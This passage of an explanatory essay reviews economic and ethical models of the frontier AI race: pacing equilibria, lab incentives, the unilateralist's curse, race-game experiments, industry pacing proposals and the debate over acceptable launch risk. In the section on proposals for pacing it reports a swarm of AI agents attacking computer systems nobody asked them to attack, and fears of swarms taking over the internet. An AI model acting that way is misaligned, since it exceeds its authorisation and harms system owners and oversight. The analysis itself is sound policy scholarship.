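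A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a smaller rate $\beta$ when its rival does. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant $\lambda_0$, the firms discount future profits at rate $r$ and both start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, advancing together at speed $g$, their profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and nothing threatens them. For each dollar of current yearly profit, pacing is worth

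$$P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

If both race at full speed, their profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$, but a disaster may end them at any time. Racing is worth

$$R = \frac{1}{r+\lambda_0-(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which requires

$$\lambda_0 \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down, so pacing is worthwhile when the hazard it avoids is at least as large as that growth.

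One of the paper's examples uses ten years as the unit of time, with $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$, $g = 0.5$ and $r = 0.3$ a year. The firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and 5 percent if they paced, so the cutoff hazard, above which pacing is worth more than racing, is 5 percent a year. Pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profit. Racing is worth 4.3 years if the hazard is 3 percent and 3.4 years if it is 9 percent.

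Even when both firms would be better off pacing, they may race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. They find three regions, shown here for the same example.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium plans | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only | Either firm gains by breaking away from a joint slowdown |
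| 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing | A firm does best to race against a racer and to pace with a firm that will pace too |
| Above 10% | Pacing only | A firm slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does |

The upper cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$, is higher than the lower one because a firm that slows down alone loses growth while its rival keeps taking customers. Suppose a firm is exactly at the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If it slows down, it gives up growth of $(1-g)\alpha$ but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 10 percent a year, that short period of safety is worth more than the lost growth.

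In the middle region, what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 9 percent, and the leader waits at the threshold while its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief respite and ends up with 3.40 years of current profit, compared with 3.45 if it had raced from the start. That small difference is enough to make the leader race unless it trusts the rival to slow down.

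A higher shared hazard therefore favors restraint, whereas a higher background hazard favors launching sooner in Binder's and Bostrom's models. People in those models face the hazard while they wait, and a successful launch ends it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms create the hazard by moving too fast, and it ends when they let safety catch up. A developer who sees danger rising needs to know which kind of hazard it faces before deciding whether to speed up or slow down.

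The two kinds of danger can also occur together. Outside danger again acts like a higher discount rate $r$. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, $r$ doesn't appear in either cutoff, so outside danger doesn't affect the choice between racing and pacing. If that hazard instead grows as capabilities pull further ahead of safety, a higher discount rate favors racing, because the worst of the danger comes later. The model leaves out the possibility that the finished AI would remove the outside danger, which would make that danger a stronger reason to race.

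The result is less reassuring about the companies' own incentives. The firms in the example would race if the hazard were below 5 percent a year, which is equivalent to a 39 percent chance of disaster in a decade. They count only their lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold when the firms start, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races forever.

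### Hidden capabilities

Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can develop a stronger AI in secret. When the model includes a deployment lag, a rival sees a firm's progress only after that lag. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the firm that cheated has a lead it can keep.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and at or above the upper cutoff it can work at any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing works only up to a maximum lag. With the same yearly figures and a constant hazard, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about two years at a 7 percent hazard and six years at 9 percent. At 5 percent, pacing fails at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from revealing internal progress, for example by letting in outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

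Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint easier. The results differ because the firms can respond in different ways. If a firm can respond only by cutting corners, knowing that a rival is close behind pushes it to do so. If firms can also match each other's restraint, that knowledge lets them check that nobody is cheating. Real companies do observe and respond to one another, which favors Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if outsiders can measure a company's progress before it deploys.

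### Why labs race so fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan separates the motives for racing. He uses the same 18-month period as in his model of pauses, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, but now includes three labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

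A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by enough. With $N$ labs, the required reduction is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the market and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Gan's main scenario, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month:

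| Motive | Contribution per month |
|---|---|
| Discounting, because later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| The hazard externality, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50% |
| The contest for commercial leadership | 7.5% |

If all labs followed the same rule, only the 0.25 percent would remain. The contest between them would disappear because some lab wins the prize whatever speed they share, and the industry as a whole would take all of the hazard into account.

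The contest and the hazard externality also reinforce each other. Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, and removing the externality alone lowers it to 33 percent. The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and coordination if removed first and 39 percent if removed after the externality, or 65 percent on average. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent.

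These percentages come from a scenario and partly reflect its assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. Since discounting and the externality were too weak to explain such a high share, the contest had to account for the rest. It is still plausible that labs race partly to win, but the model cannot show how much of real racing this motive explains.

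A version of Binder's warning about safety techniques also appears in the model. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the labs kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would respond by racing faster, so it would fall only to 66 percent. Adding competitors also raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four or five.

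One lab slowing down alone reduces the danger much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop equal to 27 percent of the reduction that the three could achieve together. Slowing down alone still does some good, but the lab gives up its chance of leadership and the world remains very dangerous.

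Gan finds one other way to remove both motives. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. They would then slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. In practice, labs publish late and omit some findings, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### The most alarmed developer launches first

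Developers can launch too early even if they don't care about winning. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, the action happens if even one of them mistakenly thinks it is a good idea. The more people who could act alone, the more likely such a mistake becomes.

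The decision to launch an AI depends on estimates of the outside danger and of the launch's own risk. Suppose the true background hazard is 1 percent a year, the launch risk starts at 20 percent and $k$ is 0.1. The best plan is to wait about eight years, until the launch risk has fallen to 9 percent. Now suppose five developers estimate the hazard independently, and each has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. The highest of the five estimates will typically be about 2.2 percent. The developer who makes it will launch after one year, accepting a launch risk of 18 percent, while the other four are still waiting.

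Nobody in this example is selfish or careless, and the estimates are right on average. But when developers follow the argument for accepting more risk, one developer's overestimate of the danger from rivals leads all of them to launch. That developer launches even sooner if it also underestimates the risk of its own AI.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for instance by acting only if a majority would. A developer can also treat the others' restraint as evidence. If four equally informed developers think that the danger doesn't yet justify a launch, the fifth has probably overestimated it. This evidence is weaker if the four are holding back for another reason, such as having no AI ready. A rule that lets any one developer block a launch has the opposite fault, because the least alarmed developer would decide for everyone.

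### People playing the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how pairs of online participants behave in a simple race between rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

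Winners, but not losers, could lose everything if they had chosen Unsafe. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. They had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behavior. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, people chose Unsafe more often. (One figure caption reports the reverse, but the regressions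 and the discussion agree that higher risk reduced unsafe play.)

The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers had not planned. People were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

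The paper takes its title from the claim that falling behind makes people reckless, but the evidence for that claim is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis included players' opening moves. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with being behind associated with fewer Unsafe choices.

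The experiment supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another. But it cannot test whether a shared hazard encourages restraint, because each player's setbacks hurt only that player. Every player also had a rival, so the results cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI language models and extended it to as many as five players. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond very differently to an opponent's moves or to their own position. Some recalled the rules well but made mistakes tracking the state of the race or calculating payoffs. Relabelling the choices could also change what a model did. These results are a poor guide to how AI companies will behave, but they would matter if companies let AI agents make competitive decisions.

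### The careful leader

Developers who worry about safety often argue that if someone is going to build a dangerous AI, it should be them. The same reasoning underlies clauses in some companies' safety rules that take competitors' actions into account. In the extension of Binder's model, this argument can justify raising the accepted risk from 1 to 25 percent if the rival would launch at a 50 percent risk.

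That increase depends on three assumptions. The leader's AI must be safer than the rival's would be when the rival launched. The leader's success must stop the rival from launching, or people would face both launch risks. And the leader's speed must not make the rival faster or more reckless, because the formula treats the rival's plans as fixed.

A developer can easily be wrong about how reckless its rival is. Suppose two developers are equally careful and each would face a 20 percent risk of failure if it launched today, but each believes the other would launch at a 50 percent risk. Both would then accept a risk of up to 25 percent, so they are ready to launch today, with an 80 percent chance of success. If they had understood and trusted each other, they would have waited 30 years and had a 96 percent chance of success.

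Amodei defends a different version of the reply. He describes Anthropic's "Race to the Top" as an attempt to show that responsible practices are possible and to spread them through competition for staff and customers, not to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. But he concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

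Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei admits that the strategy partly works from behind, so a company could also set the example from second place. This is a strong objection to staying in front, though it leaves open whether a company that fell far behind would keep enough influence.

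Amodei's strategy is most likely to work when safety measures are easy to copy and the leader's extra speed adds little to the race. It is weakest when safety requires going slower, because a rival that copies everything except the slower pace gains an advantage. By 2026, Amodei himself thought that setting a voluntary example was no longer enough.

### Proposals for pacing

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little about dangerous ones by studying them. Now that researchers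 have current models to study, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to doing on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, he proposed legislation that would also require risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

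The evaluators would address the problem of hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model by helping rivals discover a breakthrough sooner, which makes cheating less profitable. But that helps only in the middle region, where the hazard is high enough for companies to prefer joint pacing to racing. If companies think the danger is small, they will race even under close monitoring.

The AI Futures Project proposes capping each company's risk, with outside assessors estimating the risk and the government enforcing the limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that the cap cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent in the group's worked example. Fudenberg and Koh note that the group's plan also describes how the threat of sabotaging a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Such a threat could deter cheating,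 but a mistaken accusation might start the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, proposed a limit on capability itself. In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that companies should keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the labs would agree on these limits and would need safeguards before each step up. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, with capabilities rising only as fast as safety allows. Everyone in their model can see the threshold, but real companies would have to agree on how to measure capability and safety.

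On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't cover the speed of development. Gan's model suggests that it won't slow the race, since each lab still gains as much by speeding up. In the model, even if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would race faster and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent. If they also followed a common speed rule, the chance would be 4 percent.

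A voluntary promise to slow down fails in Gan's model because each lab chooses one speed for the whole period and does best by breaking the promise. It can succeed in Fudenberg and Koh's model if each firm expects its rival to race as soon as the rival detects cheating. A promise without monitoring is close to Gan's case. Embedded evaluators could bring it closer to Fudenberg and Koh's, provided rivals learn of the evaluators' findings quickly enough to respond.

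Another question is who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on speed could preserve that lead. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, which is a reason to distrust limits that the leading companies write for themselves, but the objection doesn't apply to a limit that a government sets and enforces.

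A partial agreement may also achieve disappointingly little. In the example at the start of this section, an agreement that removed all the danger from the race raised the chance of success from 80 to 94 percent. If it covered only half of that danger, because some developers refused to join, the best chance of success would be 83 percent. The developers who had signed would again have to treat the danger from those who hadn't as part of the background hazard, and they should still launch after seven years, at a risk of 10 percent.

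## Which dangers count, and whose

People who agree on every fact about AI can still accept very different launch risks, depending on whether they count only extinction in the background hazard, as Binder does, or every death, as Bostrom does. With $k = 0.1$, Binder's formula gives an accepted risk of about 0.001 percent if the only danger is natural extinction, and 20 percent if the danger is ordinary mortality at Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent a year.

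### The chance of extinction without AI

Natural extinction is the easiest of these dangers to put a limit on. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned from how long humans have already lasted. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. With a constant hazard, the chance of that would have been below one in ten if the hazard had been higher than

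$$\frac{\ln 10}{200{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{87{,}000}$$

a year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000. For near certainty, they also calculated the hazard at which 200,000 years of survival would have been a one-in-a-million event. That limit is 1 in 14,000 a year, which still gives an accepted risk of only 0.07 percent.

One objection is that a species that died out early could not study its own record, so the survivors will always find a reassuring one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate. Under that assumption, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limit, because a species that survived despite a high hazard would probably have developed science early and have only a short record to study. The objection is serious only if science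 takes a long and almost fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

No comparable record exists for dangers people have created, so estimates rest on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast disasters up to 2100 and tried to persuade one another. It counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 0.074 percent chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, and the median nuclear specialist gave 0.55 percent. Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with the institute, reports extinction estimates of 0.012 percent from superforecasters and 1.01 percent from specialists for natural and engineered pathogens combined.

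The table converts such estimates into a constant yearly hazard and then into an accepted risk, with $k = 0.1$. The forecasters' rows combine their figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens.

| What $\lambda$ counts | Estimate | Hazard per year | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction | below 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons or pathogens, superforecasters | 0.09% by 2100 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
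| Extinction from nuclear weapons or pathogens, specialists | 1.6% by 2100 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Ord's man-made risks other than AI | 8% in a century | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Deaths of people now alive, at today's rate | 0.76% a year | 0.76% | 7% |
| Deaths of people now alive, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% a year | 2.5% | 20% |

The estimates of man-made extinction differ by a factor of more than fifty, but none justifies accepting even a 1 percent launch risk. The higher estimates are also the least reliable. Only 13 nuclear specialists and 7 biological ones gave the figures above, and the institute recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they probably worry more than most people in their fields. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, contrast Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with an earlier study that called the chance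 of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", and note that the philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's figure too high. Ord claims only that his numbers are the right order of magnitude.

The background hazard $\lambda$ should exclude the danger of the launch, which the formula already counts as $q$. A common mistake is to use an estimate of total extinction risk for $\lambda$. Ord puts that total at about one in six for the century, which would give an accepted risk of 1.8 percent, but more than half of it comes from AI. Including the AI portion in $\lambda$ would make a dangerous AI a reason to launch sooner.

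The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström (2025) explains in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that Aaronson defends this figure by pointing to everything else that threatens humanity. In Binder's formula, an accepted risk of 2 percent requires a background hazard of about 0.2 percent a year, or 18 percent over a century, which is more than twice Ord's estimate for dangers other than AI. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate could still reach 2 percent by assuming slower safety research, with $k$ at 0.04 instead of 0.1.

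The choice of which disasters count as final matters almost as much as their probability. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and specialists gave 8 percent. Someone who thought civilisation would never recover from such a war could treat it like extinction and would accept a launch risk of 0.5 or 1.1 percent. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave people much less able to deal with other threats. Part of its danger therefore belongs in $\lambda$ even under the strictest definition of a final disaster.

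### People now alive, or everyone who might live

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is mostly ethical. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and the only people who count are those who exist or will exist whatever we decide. On an impersonal view, the loss of a good life counts even if the person who would have lived it is never born.

The best argument for the person-affecting view is that harm needs a victim. A woman who dies of cancer next year loses the decades she would have had. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived in the year 3000 never exist, so nobody suffers that loss. The view also prevents future people from vastly outweighing the living. Bostrom conservatively estimates that $10^{16}$ people could live on Earth in the future, more than a million for every person alive today. If each of them counts as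 much as a living person, the deaths of the eight billion people alive today make up less than a millionth of the loss from extinction.

The best argument for the impersonal view is a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to imagine a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and another that kills everyone. He thought the deaths of the last 1 percent made a far greater difference than the deaths of the first 99, because survivors could rebuild and the rest of history could still happen. Most people who agree are giving weight to lives that have not begun.

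Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that almost any delay is worthwhile if it makes survival more likely. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a 1 percent chance of losing that future is as large an expected loss as a delay of ten million years. Ordinary deaths during the delay still matter, but far less than the loss of that future, so only extinction and similar disasters belong in $\lambda$.

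This argument assumes that humanity can have a long future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if man-made hazards never fall towards zero, a catastrophe must happen eventually. At a constant risk of 0.08 percent a year, humanity could expect to last about 1,250 more years rather than a billion. The impersonal view therefore favors patience only if people can expect to become much safer eventually, and it gives them a reason to find out what would make them safer.

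Many people hold neither view in its pure form. Let $w$ be the value of humanity's future beyond the people now alive, relative to the lives that those people would enjoy after a successful launch. A disaster or a failed launch destroys both. Ordinary deaths, at rate $\lambda_p$, reduce only the benefit to people now alive, while extinction, at rate $\lambda_e$, threatens the rest. If the residual hazard is negligible, a short wait is worthwhile while

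$$(1+w)\,kq > (\lambda_p + w\lambda_e)(1-q),$$

so the accepted risk today is

$$q^* = \frac{\bar\lambda}{\bar\lambda+k}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{\lambda_p + w\lambda_e}{1+w}.$$

A person with mixed values should use a weighted average of the mortality and extinction hazards. The following figures use 2.5 percent for mortality and 0.08 percent for extinction.

| Weight on humanity's future ($w$) | Average hazard | Accepted risk today |
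|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Unlimited | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Astronomical estimates of the future's value matter very little here. Someone who values the whole of humanity's future at only ten times the lives of the present generation accepts less than a sixth of the risk that a purely person-affecting calculation allows. A weight of a hundred gives nearly the same answer as a weight of a trillion.

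### The replies to Bostrom's paper

Many of Bostrom's earlier readers knew him for defending the interests of future generations, and the 2026 paper dismayed some of them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's restriction to people now alive a kind of deniability clause. He argues that it lets Bostrom answer objections to an early launch by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies, while politicians and AI executives take the paper as permission to hurry. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

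When he posted the paper, Bostrom wrote that he had set aside the impersonal analysis because the text was getting too long, and that he might never do it. In the discussion that followed, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct. He thought it might be one member of a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share the decision, and that it was useful to work out separately what each theory implies. The paper also states that its analysis does not support any particular policy.

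That is a good defence of the calculations, and the weighted average above is one way to give other members of the parliament a vote. It is a weaker defence of the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which Bostrom offers as a possible practical conclusion, because a conclusion about what to do has to count every member's vote and he has counted only one. Häggström's complaint about the order of publication, by contrast, concerns Bostrom's priorities and doesn't show an error in the argument.

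A reader on the forum LessWrong attacked the calculation more directly, starting from a footnote where Bostrom says the launch risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. In his simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a deal that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the others 1,400 years of life. The reader expected almost everyone to find such a deal horrible. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is even worse, because the deal leaves survivors who can have descendants.

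The objection also applies at less extreme figures. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32 percent, and the equivalent deal kills about a third of humanity. Bostrom answered that there may be a moral difference between going out to kill people at random and allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same on paper. He added that a lottery leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and that many people would mind this inequality even if everyone had started with the same chance.

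Neither reply fully answers the point. Particular people decide to launch an AI, so "allowing progress" describes their action too favorably. The inequality makes the deal worse, although the survivors and their descendants make it better in another respect. But the comparison goes too far if it condemns every gamble whose bad outcome would be terrible if it were certain. A vaccine that kills one recipient in a million would kill about 8,000 people if everyone on Earth took it, and most people would still approve of it if the disease were bad enough. The vaccine differs from an AI launch in that its risk is much smaller and people can refuse it.

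Another critic objected that people now alive care about the future, so a calculation that leaves it out misrepresents their interests. Bostrom replied that governments take an even narrower view than his paper does. They give little weight to living foreigners or to people who may live thousands of years from now. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on benefits for current citizens, and they leave large debts to the next generation.

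The critic agreed that governments don't treat future people equally but denied that they are indifferent to extinction. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived a full and happy life. Any politician would call this a catastrophe, though on Bostrom's assumptions nobody now alive would lose any years of life. The critic has the stronger argument. Public budgets are evidence that governments give the future a low weight, and the table shows that even a low weight greatly reduces the accepted risk.

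### Why the old and the ill should want an earlier launch

People who care only about their own lifespan also disagree, because they face different hazards. Bostrom's 2.5 percent is an average over a lifetime. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already faces only the low hazard that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so launching now would not make that person immediately safer, and the accepted risk is zero. For someone with a 5 percent chance of dying this year, roughly the figure for an 80-year-old, the accepted risk is 32 percent.

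These differences lead to very different launch dates. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The 80-year-old should want to launch today. The 20-year-old should want to wait about 24 years, until the risk is down to 1.6 percent, if their chance of dying doubles every eight years after the age of 30, as it roughly does in rich countries. A patient whose disease carries a hazard of 100 percent a year, which leaves an average of one year to live, would accept a launch risk of 90 percent.

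Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they too should prefer an early date. But he warns against inferring anyone's opinions from these interests. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and her grandson may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects such concerns to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that these concerns cover only people already alive, whereas he also cares about later generations.

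In conflicts like this, prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this view generally favors an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and would gain from one. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that their people have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries.

The argument depends on whether we judge who is badly off by years left or by years lived. Giving extra weight to people with the fewest years left favors the old and moves the launch earlier, while giving it to those who have lived the fewest years favors the young and moves it later. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old has no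 stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people of about 80 will probably have the shortest, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already outlived most others. This again favors an early launch. A "full cup" view, on which life after about 70 adds little, would favor a much later launch, because the old would gain little from it and the young could lose a great deal. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

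The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show who is worst off. Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without the AI. A prioritarian could instead rank them by how they fare once the gamble is over. If the launch failed, children would have had the shortest lives, and giving priority to people with the shortest lives would count heavily against taking the risk. Whether priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch therefore depends on which ranking is used, and prioritarians disagree about that.

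### Imposing the gamble on people who have not agreed

Bostrom's heart patient agrees to the operation, but Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening bridge and asks the passengers whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers should refuse, but the driver does ask them, whereas AI companies have not asked the people whose lives they may be risking.

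In medicine, consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström concedes that this rule cannot apply directly to a technology that affects everyone. If every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. If not everyone has one, some people face the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that this is no longer informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

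Not everyone consents to waiting, either. A dying patient who wants an early launch cannot opt out of other people's caution, and one of Bostrom's defenders compared a government ban to holding a surgeon at gunpoint. The comparison fails because this operation might kill everyone in the hospital, not just the patient, and people are justified in using force to prevent that. Delay also leaves the survivors free to launch later, whereas a failed launch takes that choice away from everyone.

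A majority vote would probably produce a stricter standard than Bostrom's average, even if all voters were selfish. Half of the world's people are younger than about 31. If a voter of that age has a 0.2 percent chance of dying each year, Bostrom's formula gives an accepted risk of about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent for his average person. The old and the ill, who have the strongest interest in an early launch, would lose the vote. Bostrom worries that the launch could be postponed forever, because each new group in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting. A democratic decision would need some way to give weight to people who cannot wait.

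Consent to one launch would not cover the next. Häggström points out that if 2 percent were an acceptable risk for each new AI model, extinction would become more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. It would take exactly 35 releases, and a public that had voted for a 2 percent risk would have good reason to feel deceived.

### Where evidence could help

The tournament's forecasters disagreed about nuclear extinction largely because of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and destroys harvests. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, one group of scientists estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, while another expects much less smoke and milder effects. Better climate models could narrow this gap, but settling the dispute would hardly affect the launch, because the accepted risk is 0.01 percent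 using superforecasters' nuclear estimate alone and 0.07 percent using specialists'.

Pathogens matter somewhat more, because specialists and superforecasters are much further apart on them and the specialists' estimate is higher than their nuclear one. The two groups' short-term records give little reason to trust one over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists had given only a 21 percent chance, and superforecasters 9 percent, to the score that AI reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. If AI makes it easier to design pathogens, forecasts of pathogen risk from 2022 may therefore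 be too low. Debate alone is unlikely to narrow the disagreement much, since Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, records that months of argument barely brought the two sides closer.

Evidence about people's preferences could make a bigger difference. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. Researchers could test this with careful surveys and ask how much weight people give to humanity's survival after their own deaths. The answers would suggest a value for $w$ and matter greatly to anyone who thinks a launch needs public consent. But they would not show that the public was right, because no survey or forecast can establish whether a person who is never born has lost anything, or whether a majority may risk the lives of those who vote no.

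People can sometimes agree on what to do without settling those questions. With $k = 0.1$ and Ord's estimates, someone who counts only extinction and someone who uses Bostrom's mortality rate would both wait if the launch risk were above 20 percent and both launch if it were below 0.8 percent. Their ethical disagreement affects the decision only if the launch risk is between those two figures.

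## Whether launching removes the danger and waiting makes it safer

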